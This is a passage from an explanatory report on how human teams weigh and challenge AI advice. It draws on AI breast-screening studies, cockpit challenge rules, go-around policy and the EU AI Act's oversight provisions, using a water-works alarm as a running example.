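| Third reader, Germany | 17.3% (149 of 861) | 6.7% (10) | 12 |

The German conference recalled about four times the share of AI flags that the other two panels did. Its PPV was about a third of theirs, and it found only slightly more cancers per flag. We would expect this if PPV mostly reflects how strict a panel is. The three studies used different AI systems, thresholds and populations, and two of them include only about ten cancers each, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives little reason to think that a panel could recall many more of the AI's flags and still find cancer in a fifth of those it recalls.

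The London study provides a better test because it includes follow-up of the dismissed women. Its panels overruled the AI on the 93 women with cancer and on 2,307 without it, so about 3.9% of the overruled flags belonged to women who had cancer within 39 months. Recalling all these women would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer, or about 48 counting only those whose cancer the AI had marked correctly. In the human arm, there were between four and five needless recalls for each cancer found.

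On these figures, the panels could reasonably reject most of the AI's flags. Accepting all the flags would make sense only if missing one of these cancers were at least 25 times as harmful as a needless recall. Some people would accept that trade-off, since a needless recall usually means an anxious week or two and a further scan. But the programme holds its own readers to a much stricter standard. It would be better to help panels distinguish the 93 women from the other 2,307.

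Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German study were of a type that tends to grow slowly, so some women might be treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. The AI also missed 13 cancers that the human readers caught, including four of an aggressive type, triple-negative. Lehnen and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small to show a pattern, but the results are a reason to keep human readers as well as the AI.

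### Telling readers where an opinion came from

The panels in London knew which opinion came from the AI, because its marks appeared on the images. Sossavi and colleagues tested whether that knowledge matters by randomising it. They used mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each case first. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision, acting as both second reader and arbiter. The researchers revealed whether the marks came from a person or the AI in half the cases, and concealed it in the rest by showing all marks as plain boxes.

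The final decisions, made after a radiologist had reviewed the AI's work, had a sensitivity of 85.2%, a specificity of 79.5% and an accuracy of 80.8%. The paper's abstract presents these as the AI's figures, but the AI's own performance is in the results section.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
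| Radiologist alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist, then another radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Reviewing the AI's work improved accuracy by nearly seven percentage points, while reviewing a colleague's hardly changed it. The AI made more mistakes, so reviewers had more to correct. To separate this effect from the reviewers' behaviour, the researchers compared cases in which the first reader, whether AI or colleague, had been equally right or wrong. In those cases, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. The researchers attribute this mainly to reviewers removing the AI's false alarms.

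The reviewers rejected more of the AI's bad advice, but also more of its good advice. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged and none that a radiologist had correctly flagged.

Distrust of the AI can't be the whole explanation, since the reviewers didn't know the source in six of those 13 cases. The cancers were mostly small or faint, with a median size of 11 millimetres, and the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to them. The AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognise than a colleague's. Reviewers corrected 63% of the alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. The analysis accounted for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was.

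Disclosure helped overall. Reviewers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of all readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. Most readings contained no mistake, so the share of mistakes that reviewers caught was higher than these figures. The odds of a correct final decision were about 1.4 times as high with disclosure. Disclosure did not seem to make reviewers dismiss more correct flags. They dismissed seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't, though these numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

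Hiding the source to prevent prejudice may therefore stop reviewers from using what they know about the AI. All the reviewers had read a page about the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which they could use only if they knew which marks were the AI's. Without that page, the label might only have made them suspicious of machines in general.

The experiment had only four reviewers, who did not have the women's earlier mammograms, and its cases included a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. A higher share of cancers changes how people read mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59% of examinations in a similar cancer-rich test, but readers had flagged only 34% of the same examinations in ordinary screening. The experiment's comparison between disclosure and concealment is more reliable than any of its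 individual rates.

Knowing which colleague gave an opinion may also matter. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 81 pairs of human readers. Depending on the pair, arbiters recalled anywhere from none to all of the women the two readers disagreed about. The extremes probably come from pairs with few disagreements. Even so, a panel needs to know whether the person who flagged a case flags rarely or often.

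### Asking the first reader to look again

Before involving a third party, a programme can ask the person who disagrees with the AI to reconsider. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how twelve German screening sites did this in a study of 461,818 women. If a radiologist reading the images unaided judged them normal but the AI classified them as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. If the radiologist accepted the alert, the case went to the usual consensus conference.

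Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The conferences recalled 541 of the women, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer. That is about 91 cancers per 1,000 alerts, compared with about 10 per 1,000 in the three studies above. The other reader might have flagged some of these women anyway, so some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the alerts.

The AI's threshold probably explains much of the difference. Only the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations triggered the German safety net, while the AI in Aberdeen flagged over 12% that routine reading had passed. Radiologists who rarely see an alert, and often find it justified, have a reason to take the next one seriously. The German radiologists also formed their own view first, as a team should before it sees AI advice.

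The same study also covers cases where a radiologist was suspicious of an examination the AI had labelled normal, as it did with more than half of all examinations. These cases still went to a conference. Among women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI support, this happened 8,032 times and led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers. If the conferences had always deferred to the AI when it labelled an examination normal, they would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall, or about 94 for each cancer missed. An arbiter who knew these numbers could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose examination the AI had labelled normal.

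Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mostly for images already labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, though a randomised trial would be more convincing. They also do not yet know how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

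### What an arbiter needs to see

An arbiter first needs the evidence behind each opinion. A verdict of "recall" or "close the intake" gives the arbiter nothing to examine, and a mark in the wrong place can discredit a correct verdict. The crew should tell the engineer on the phone which readings set off the alarm and which probe the technician cleaned. If the software can't show what its alarm depends on, the crew should say so, and the engineer should not treat an innocent explanation for one reading as proof that the river is clean.

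An arbiter should look at this evidence before hearing what each person wants. The pairs in London partly did this, since they viewed the current and earlier images before they saw the first reader's opinion or the AI's marks. At the works, the supervisor could read out the sensor data before saying that two people want to close the intake and one doesn't.

The arbiter also needs to know what information the AI did not use. In Aberdeen, the senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the AI's 1,345 flags. They dismissed 54% of those because earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used, showed no notable change. They dismissed another 30% because the features were harmless and 7% because the flagged feature was calcium in blood vessels. If the same information is missing every time, the AI's designers should add it, and the arbiter should have it to hand until they do. At the works, that information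 is in the technician's cleaning log.

The Google system calculated a confidence score for each suspicious area but did not display it, so a borderline mark looked the same as a near-certain one. Warren and colleagues suggest showing these scores and the suspected type of abnormality, but a raw score means little to most people. It would help more to show how often flags with a similar score turned out to be cancer, counting only cases in which a human reader had disagreed with the AI. An AI's overall accuracy includes the easy cases on which everyone agrees, which the arbiter never sees.

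Arbiters also need fewer false alarms. Of the 8,732 cases in London, 8,148 involved no cancer, and anyone who rejects many flags may begin to reject them by habit. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes researchers who want AI companies to focus on avoiding missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. The London results suggest that false alarms do more harm than this implies, since arbiters can miss correct flags among them. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter threshold would have cut the extra reviews in Aberdeen from 1,345 to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 additional cancers.

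The reviews need not take long. The Aberdeen panel spent under 30 seconds on 63% of its cases, and recalled a larger share of the women whose images it studied for longer. Suspicious images naturally take more time, so this doesn't show that slower reviews find more cancer. But a reader had already dismissed four of the 11 cancers in ordinary arbitration, and a second review with the AI's marks on the screen changed the outcome.

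A recall only gathers more information, which limits how far the screening results apply elsewhere. The panel decides whether to bring a woman in for an ultrasound or another scan, not whether she has cancer. The closest equivalent at the works is sending the technician for a hand sample, while closing the intake is more like starting treatment. An arbiter there should be free to order the sample instead of choosing between the two sides, as long as there is enough stored water and the spill is slow enough to allow time for it.

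Finally, arbiters need to learn how their decisions turned out. Recalled women soon get a diagnosis, so a panel quickly hears about its needless recalls, but it may wait three years to hear about a cancer it dismissed, if anyone tells it. A panel that hears mostly about its false alarms will tend to become more reluctant to recall women. To correct this, a programme can trace the women whose flags the panel rejected and show the panel those images again with the later diagnosis.

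## How a junior member challenges the decision

An engineer who arbitrates by phone will hear about the cleaned probe only if someone mentions it, and the most junior of the three people on shift is the most likely to do so. A challenge rule makes objecting look like part of the job rather than insubordination. Crew resource management (CRM) courses teach two such procedures. One is a series of increasingly direct statements, and the other sets out what happens if a colleague ignores two challenges.

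### From a question to a demand

In graded assertiveness, the speaker starts with mild wording and becomes more direct if that doesn't work. A common version, PACE, has four steps: the speaker asks a question (probe), explains the concern (alert), proposes a different action (challenge), and tells the others to stop (emergency). Hospitals often teach a shorter version called CUS, which moves from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "This is a safety issue."

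Suppose the AI at the water works raises its alarm at 2:00 a.m., and the supervisor has until 2:30 to decide whether to close the intake. The technician begins by asking which readings set off the alarm. The supervisor answers that the screen doesn't show that, but the system reports 92% confidence.

"I cleaned the river probe at ten," the technician says. "I'm worried it changed the readings." The operator replies that the system would have allowed for it.

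"It can't have, because it doesn't get the cleaning log. We should test a sample by hand before we close. That takes 15 minutes, and we have 30." The supervisor says they can test the water afterwards, and reaches for the controls.

"Don't close the gates until I've tested the water," says the technician. "If you haven't heard from me by twenty past two, close them." The supervisor agrees to wait.

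The opening question would have achieved nothing alone, because the supervisor could answer it without learning about the probe. The next statement supplied the missing fact, and the proposal gave the crew a way to check it in the time available. The final demand had a deadline. Without one, a slow test or a dead radio would have kept the intake open, and the technician would effectively have vetoed the AI's advice.

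Going through all four steps takes time, so a speaker with only seconds left should start with the demand. A hint may be enough if the listener is already paying attention, and hospital staff may prefer one in front of an awake patient. But a busy listener can easily miss a hint.

### What happens after two challenges

The two-challenge rule began as a way to deal with incapacitated pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation (1988) described United Airlines' version, the "two-communication" rule. If a pilot didn't respond properly to two remarks, or didn't respond at all to one about a serious departure from procedure, the other pilot was to suspect incapacitation. Most flight managers added that if the flight was about to become unsafe, the pilot who wasn't flying should take control.

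The US Army's version works in much the same way. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, quotes an Army aviation manual that lets one crew member automatically take over the duties of another who fails to respond to two consecutive challenges. Purtee (2012), in *Crew Coordination Saved the Day*, describes using the rule in an Apache helicopter. The instructor in command was descending towards a parked helicopter. Purtee asked twice, "Do you have the helicopter?" He got no answer, so he took the controls and climbed away. The instructor's reply was missing because his microphone had failed, not because he had ignored Purtee.

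This was an easy case because the two pilots were peers and had discussed the rule when they started flying together. It also involved silence, which the Army's rule covers. A captain who says "No, carry on" has responded, so the rule, read literally, gives the challenger no right to take over.

A team could treat a reply as no reply if it does not address the reason for the objection. "The system is 92% sure" would not count because it does not address the cleaned probe. If the reply is "The monitoring station upstream has detected it too," the technician should give way. A broader rule that treated every unsatisfactory reply as no reply would let any junior member take control after two failed objections, even mistaken ones.

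In the hospital form of challenge, control stays with the person who has it and the dispute goes to more senior staff. *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), tells staff to voice a concern at least twice if a colleague ignores it. The colleague must acknowledge the concern. If the outcome is still unacceptable, staff should go to a supervisor, then further up the chain of command if needed, and tell the whole team that they have done so. AHRQ advises keeping the rule for situations with a high risk of harm.

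In AHRQ's example, an aide at a care home sees a dietary worker deliver a regular meal to a resident who has just had a tooth out. The worker points to the menu card, which lists a "regular diet". The aide explains about the tooth, and the worker takes the tray back to ask his supervisor. Like the AI at the works, the menu card was out of date because nobody had entered a recent event.

Under the hospital version of the procedure, the technician at the works would phone the off-shift engineer after a second refusal. This is less drastic than letting the technician take over the gates, but it depends on the engineer answering in time.

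### What cockpit recordings show

Both procedures assume that junior members often keep quiet or give up too soon. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) tested this in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, using transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They coded 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. On average, 14% of turns were safety voice, meaning that someone raised a concern about a hazard. Crews raised at least one concern in all but two of the accidents.

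The count includes concerns that captains raised, and one remark was enough, however late or vague, so it doesn't show that junior crew members nearly always challenged their captains. Noort and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier estimate that people voice about 44% of their concerns, but the two figures measure different things. In their count, a crew that voiced one concern and kept quiet about nine others would still have spoken up.

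The researchers also examined safety listening, or how others responded to a concern. They scored the response over the next three turns as −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly responded badly. On Kalitta flight 808, for example, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others looked for a light near the runway. Two unanswered challenges would have met the Army's condition for taking over, but a flight engineer has no flight controls.

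Noort and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how crews responded to concerns. Those 33 accidents support this, but in another 82 every response was favourable and the aircraft still crashed. One crew acknowledged a flock of birds too late to avoid it. Another understood that its engines were failing but couldn't fix them because the engines had taken in ice. In some of these accidents, better listening would have helped only if someone had raised the concern earlier.

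The recordings also can't show how often speaking up prevents an accident, because they contain only accidents. Suppose 20 crews stay silent in a dangerous situation and two of them crash, a rate of 10%. If the other 170 crashes come from 10,000 crews that spoke up, speaking up cuts the risk to 1.7%. If they come from 1,700 crews, the rate is also 10%, and speaking up makes no difference. The accident recordings would look the same either way, so researchers would need recordings from close calls and ordinary flights, which airlines guard carefully.

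### Good and bad responses to a concern

In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) later studied 45 flightdeck transcripts, including some from close calls. Fifteen came from incidents with deaths, 15 from incidents with damage but no deaths, and 15 from incidents with neither.

The same researchers turned their findings into a six-category coding scheme in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025). The categories are shown here with invented replies to the technician.

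| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Implementing | "Go and test it. We'll wait until twenty past." |
| Declining a mistaken concern | "The station upstream has found it too, so we're closing." |
| Questioning | "Which probe did you clean?" |
| Elaborating | "That probe drifted after the last cleaning as well." |
| Dismissing | "The system knows what it's doing." |
| Token listening | "Good point," says the supervisor, and closes the gates. |

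The first four responses engage with the concern, and the last two don't. A supervisor can listen well and still follow the AI, so this grouping improves on the earlier scoring, which treated disagreeing with a concern as worse than silence, even when the concern was wrong.

Declining and dismissing can be hard to tell apart. Coders agreed well overall, but they differed noticeably in how often they used the labels for declining, dismissing and token listening, all of which were rare. They also knew how each incident had turned out, while a supervisor making the decision doesn't yet know whether the technician is right. A team should therefore judge a reply by whether it addresses the junior member's reason.

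In the coding scheme, amplifying means that a third person repeats a concern more directly. The crew of Air Canada flight 759 had mistakenly lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. They told the controller they could see lights on the runway. The controller correctly replied that nobody else was on the runway, but this didn't reveal the mistake. Then a pilot in one of the waiting aircraft said, "Where's this guy going? He's on the taxiway!", and the controller told the crew to abandon the landing. The operator at the works could amplify a concern by telling the supervisor, "We need an answer about that probe before we close."

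Pandolfo's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, applied the scheme to 412 incidents. Engaging with concerns helped teams regain an accurate picture of what was happening, which was associated with less severe outcomes. Including close calls makes this comparison possible, but the data still leave out crews that resolved a problem before it became an incident. Some dangers also leave more time for both discussion and recovery, which could make listening look more effective than it is.

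### The crash at Lubbock

At 4:37 a.m. on 27 January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo plane crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas. Both pilots survived, but the captain was seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed their conversation from the cockpit recording.

The first officer was flying the approach through freezing drizzle when the wing flaps failed to extend properly. The captain said they had no flaps, then took out a flashlight and checked the circuit breakers behind her seat without explaining his plan. Their training called for them to abandon the landing and climb away, known as a go-around, and then run a checklist. Meanwhile, the aircraft slowed to 125 knots, 18 below the minimum for those conditions.

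The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, went off 57 seconds before the crash. Ten seconds later the first officer asked, "should I go around?" The captain said no and told her to keep descending. She said in a strained voice, "we're getting close here," and he took over the flying with her agreement. With 27 seconds left, the stall warning sounded again, along with an automated warning to pull up. The NTSB concluded that an immediate go-around would probably still have prevented the crash, so the first officer had 20 seconds after her question to challenge him again.

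She told investigators that asking was her way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". Yet she was flying the aircraft, and the rules already required what she was asking permission to do. Company policy required a go-around after a stick-shaker warning, and the handbook required the pilot flying to announce it. She could have said more directly, "Stick shaker, airspeed 125, going around."

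The captain's bare "no" is a clear example of dismissing. He gave no reason, so the first officer assumed he had a good one. She was still worried after he took over, but said nothing and couldn't explain why.

The authority gradient was steep. The captain had 13,935 flying hours to the first officer's 2,109, and colleagues called him a "guru". Yet she said that he asked for her opinion and had told her at the start of their time together to point out anything he did wrong. This general invitation was not enough when he rejected a particular concern.

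The NTSB cites a survey of 249 British airline pilots in which nearly 40% of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. This is compatible with pilots raising concerns in nearly all the accident recordings, since a pilot can raise one concern and withhold another.

Neither form of the two-challenge rule clearly fits Lubbock. The captain had answered, so the Army form might not have applied, and the first officer had nobody more senior in the cockpit to turn to. Airlines can avoid this by giving either pilot the right to abandon a landing. A better challenge was only one of several chances to prevent the crash. Both pilots had failed to monitor their airspeed, including while the first officer was flying, and the NTSB thought fatigue had probably impaired the captain.

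### Whether training helps

The first officer's CRM course had included two slides encouraging pilots to speak up persistently, but she couldn't remember whether it had covered assertiveness. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require role-play or simulator exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns and captains learn to support them.

In 1996, a captain landing at Houston rejected a first officer's request to abandon the landing, and the aircraft landed with its wheels up. *Assert Yourself* (Werfelman, 2011) reports that 12 of the 87 people on board had minor injuries. The NTSB then asked that pilots practise stating concerns clearly. The FAA published guidance encouraging pilots to question each other, but the NTSB considered this response inadequate.

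A medical experiment supports teaching junior members how to challenge a decision. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, taught some trainee anaesthetists ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave others only general teamwork training. The first group performed better in a simulated emergency. Since both groups had some training, the result suggests that the content of the training mattered. But a simulation involves no real patient, and a trainee may find it harder to contradict a supervisor who will write their next reference.

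Evidence about accidents is weaker. The reviews that Pollitt and colleagues cite couldn't establish that CRM training made organisations safer, partly because accidents are rare. If untrained crews had one accident per million flights and training halved the rate, a trial would need about 47 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

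Cockpit recordings can't easily fill this gap. Noort and colleagues compared recordings from accidents before and after 1981, roughly when crew resource management training began. Crews spent a smaller share of their conversation raising concerns after 1981, which may mean that they no longer had to repeat themselves. It may also mean that the training had prevented some accidents, so the later recordings included a larger share of crews it hadn't helped.

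The same paper reports that listening improved after 1981, with a p-value below 0.001. But the test statistic it gives (F = 1.685, with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, which is weak evidence of any change. At least one of the printed figures must be wrong, so the improvement needs confirmation.

Training may also work less well where people expect to defer to their superiors. Noort and colleagues measured this with a national index of power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal authority. The odds that a junior crew member's turn contained a concern were about a third lower when the index was 50 points higher. The changes after 1981 appeared mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance. The index describes the airline's country, not individual pilots, so it is only a rough guide to any particular cockpit.

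### When one side can cite the AI

A junior member might find it easier to object by pointing to a machine's data than by offering a personal opinion. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, treating a simulated patient. The teams' AI agent was a ventilator that automatically adjusted a patient's breathing support. The researchers recorded what staff did immediately after consulting the ventilator or asking a colleague for information.

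After consulting the ventilator, members of the higher-performing teams voiced a doubt or contradicted a colleague more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09, where values above 1.96 are significant). The lower-performing teams showed no reliable pattern (z = 0.87). In both groups, doubts tended to be less frequent than expected after someone asked a colleague for information.

This doesn't show that consulting the ventilator made people more willing to speak up. Staff may have checked it because they already doubted the diagnosis. Asking a colleague a question may also lead to another question, while silently looking at a screen leaves room for a comment. Higher-performing teams didn't speak up significantly more overall (5.7 times per 20 minutes, against 4.7), and they consulted the ventilator slightly less often. The published comparison also didn't separate junior speakers from senior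 ones.

The situation in the study also differs from a dispute over AI advice, because staff used the ventilator's data to question each other's ideas about the patient. The machine did not recommend a diagnosis for them to accept or reject. Whether an AI recommendation helps a junior member in a dispute probably depends on whose view it supports.

If the junior member wants to follow the AI and the senior doesn't, citing the AI can make the objection less personal. But the senior may find a machine's opinion easier to dismiss than a colleague's. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, panels acted on the AI's flags much less often than on a radiologist's. The panels may have had good reasons, and the trial did not test rank, but the result suggests that "the AI says so" is a weak opening. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may leave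 their own valid concerns unspoken. A junior member should explain which part of the AI's evidence they find convincing and add anything they have noticed themselves.

The Lubbock recording shows that support from a machine may not be enough for a junior member to change a decision. The stall warning came from conventional automation rather than AI, but it gave the first officer a strong argument for going around. She didn't mention it in her question, and the captain, who had heard it too, continued the approach.

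When a junior member wants to reject AI advice that the supervisor accepts, the supervisor can cite the AI's recommendation as well as hold higher rank. The supervisor can point to the screen instead of defending a personal judgement. Some groups in the reoffending experiment ended their disagreements in much this way, by deferring to the algorithm. The junior member's strongest response is to name something the AI did not take into account, because neither the AI's confidence nor the supervisor's experience is an answer to that objection.

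A challenge rule for AI advice should therefore require anyone who wants to follow the recommendation to answer the objection without citing the recommendation itself. The supervisor could say that a second sensor agrees, or that a spill would do too much harm to risk waiting for a sample. If nobody can give such an answer and there is time, the technician should take the sample.

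## Letting one objection stop the action

Under a challenge rule, the supervisor at the water works must answer the technician's objection but can still close the intake. Under a stop rule, one objection halts the action even if it persuades no one. Two-person confirmation is stricter, because nobody may act until two people have separately checked the advice and agreed with it.

Under either a stop rule or two-person confirmation, a single "no" prevents the action. If a distracted or timid colleague says nothing, the action goes ahead under a stop rule but not under two-person confirmation.

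### What a second judgement changes

Suppose two operators each recognise 80% of spills (their sensitivity) and 90% of clean nights (their specificity), and judge independently. If the crew closes the intake when either operator says "spill", it misses a spill only when both operators miss it:

sensitivity = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

It leaves the intake open on a clean night only when both operators recognise that the river is clean:

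specificity = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

If the crew closes only when both say "spill", both have to recognise the spill, so sensitivity falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A needless closure now requires two false alarms on the same night, so specificity rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 nights, 100 of them with a spill.

| Rule for closing the intake | Sensitivity | Specificity | Spills missed | Needless closures |
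|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 80% | 90% | 20 | 90 |
| Either says "spill" | 96% | 81% | 4 | 171 |
| Both say "spill" | 64% | 99% | 36 | 9 |

The single operator's results are exactly halfway between those of the other two rules, so adding a second operator reduces total harm under one rule and increases it under the other. Closing when either operator says "spill" prevents 16 missed spills and causes 81 more needless closures, which is worthwhile if a missed spill does more than about five times as much harm as a needless closure. If it does ten times as much, requiring both operators to agree is worse than letting one decide alone, even though it sounds more careful.

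The effect grows with team size. Seven such operators would catch only 21% of spills if all of them had to agree, but would close the intake on more than half of clean nights if any one of them could do so. Breast-screening programmes reduce this trade-off by reviewing cases that either reader flags, which removes most of the false alarms.

### When stopping is safe

Whether one objection should be enough depends on how sure the team needs to be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and H the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

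p > H / (H + B).

If H is nine times B, the threshold for acting is 90% confidence. A team that is 85% sure should hold back, so a rule that lets any doubter stop the action suits that team well.

The threshold for closing the intake is about a 9% chance of a spill, as in the voting example, because a missed spill does ten times as much harm as a needless closure. A technician who is 80% sure the river is clean would be wrong to keep the intake open on that basis, because a 20% chance of a spill is more than twice the threshold.

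Now suppose the intake is closed and the AI advises reopening it. If the advice is wrong, a spill enters the works, and if it is right, the town gets its normal supply back. H is now ten times B, so the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The works should therefore let any one member block the reopening but not the closure. A general right to stop whatever the AI recommends would do good when the AI advises reopening the intake but harm when it advises closing it.

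The same issue arises in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". At the works, the designers would have to decide which state is safe, and during a suspected spill it is usually a closed intake.

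The technician still needs a way to get the probe checked. With hours of stored water, the crew can close the gates, test a sample, and reopen them if the river is clean. If pressure in the town is already low, even a short closure may do harm, and it might be better to leave the gates open during the 15-minute test. Suppose the test is always right, and the AI has raised 18 false alarms for every 8 true ones. Waiting is then better if 15 minutes of polluted water would do less than 2.25 times the harm of a needless closure. The wait should have a deadline, like the one in the technician's challenge.

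### Either pilot can abandon a landing

At Lubbock, the first officer asked permission to go around and the captain refused. Under American advice circulated by EASA (2010), the European aviation safety agency, permission should be unnecessary. Either pilot should be able to call for a go-around if they believe conditions are unsafe, and the crew should act on the call immediately and without question, even if the crew settles other matters by consensus.

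An aircraft on approach cannot pause while its crew talks, so one pilot's objection has to trigger a climb instead, which usually gives the crew more height and more time. In terms of the two-operator example, the crew lands only if both pilots accept the landing and goes around if either does not.

Airlines add a measurable trigger to this right. An approach is unstable if, below a certain height, often 1,000 feet, the aircraft breaks set limits on its speed, rate of descent, flight path or landing configuration. Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft breaks even one limit. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews rarely comply. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews continue 95% to 97% of those to a landing.

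Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could have prevented 83% of the accidents over 16 years in which aircraft ran off a runway. They acknowledge that such estimates depend on judgements made after the event. Just over half of the landing accidents of this kind followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so a single check at 1,000 feet would have missed them.

### Why crews continue

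To find out why crews seldom break off unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent one. Some described an approach they had continued to a landing, and others described one that had ended in a go-around. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to describe one or the other, which made it less likely that the survey simply compared cautious pilots with bold ones.

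The randomly assigned pilots who described a go-around remembered the situation as riskier and less manageable than those who described a landing, with average ratings of 4.2 and 2.4 on a six-point scale. The landing group also reported more peer pressure, less support from the rest of the crew, and more inhibition because of the cockpit's authority structure. Yet the two groups rated their general willingness to challenge a colleague almost identically (4.9 and 5.0).

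What someone said at the time may have mattered more. Among pilots who had gone around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who had landed. But the go-arounds also took place in worse conditions, which could have led crews both to speak up and to go around. In the randomly assigned go-around group, 20% reported wind shear, compared with 13% of the landing group. The survey also relied on memory, and pilots who had landed safely may have remembered the approach as less dangerous than it had seemed.

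Fear of punishment for going around does little to explain why pilots continue unstable approaches. Only about 4% of the pilots who described landings said their company reprimanded people for going around, and fewer than half said it reprimanded people for continuing an unstable approach. Managers often didn't know how widespread the problem was. In a separate survey, only 14 of 128 managers correctly put their airline's compliance below 10%.

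Pilots can also learn the wrong lesson from safe landings. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that a civil aviation authority has found a worsening trend in unstable approaches. The authority warns that crews can mistake an uneventful landing for evidence that they had enough margin. Suppose one unstable approach in 10,000 ends in an accident. A pilot who continued 100 such approaches would have a 99% chance of avoiding an accident, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rule was too strict.

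Some of the rules may be too strict. Many pilots believed they could safely correct their speed or rate of descent as low as 500 feet. Crews also reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. If a stop rule applies to many approaches that would have ended safely, it exposes people to the risks of stopping, and crews learn to ignore it. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend dropping criteria that catch only very low-risk approaches. They would also let crews adjust some limits in good conditions, as long as everyone agrees beforehand and the company has set out how to do it.

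Their other recommendations make it easier for people to stop. An automatic alert can announce that an approach is unstable, so that a first officer doesn't have to contradict the captain with a personal judgement. Pilots can also make required calls on every approach, even when nothing is wrong. If they speak only when they see a problem, silence could mean that all is well, that nobody was looking, or that someone was afraid to speak. A couple of airlines told the researchers they had close to 100% compliance, so low compliance isn't inevitable.

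The works could use the same approach when an AI recommends reopening the intake. Before reopening, each member would read one measurement aloud and say "open" or "hold". If a sensor had recently been serviced or two probes gave conflicting readings, the answer would automatically be "hold".

Many industrial employers give workers of any rank a similar right, known as stop-work authority, to halt a job that looks dangerous. US regulations require offshore oil and gas operators to provide it. But workers may not use this right, just as most crews continued their approach even though airlines had given them clear permission to go around. An employer should record how often workers stop a job, what they noticed, and how long the job stayed stopped. If nobody has stopped a job for a year, the work may have been safe, or people may not believe they can use the right. Comparing the record with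 near misses would help tell which.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote systems as those that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The Commission's guidance excludes face recognition that unlocks a phone. It also excludes a camera at a stadium entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people, because people have to step in front of the camera to get in.

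The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore exempt its police forces by law, but they are not exempt automatically. A wrong identification in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake would be especially harmful.

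The requirement isn't yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for this category of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

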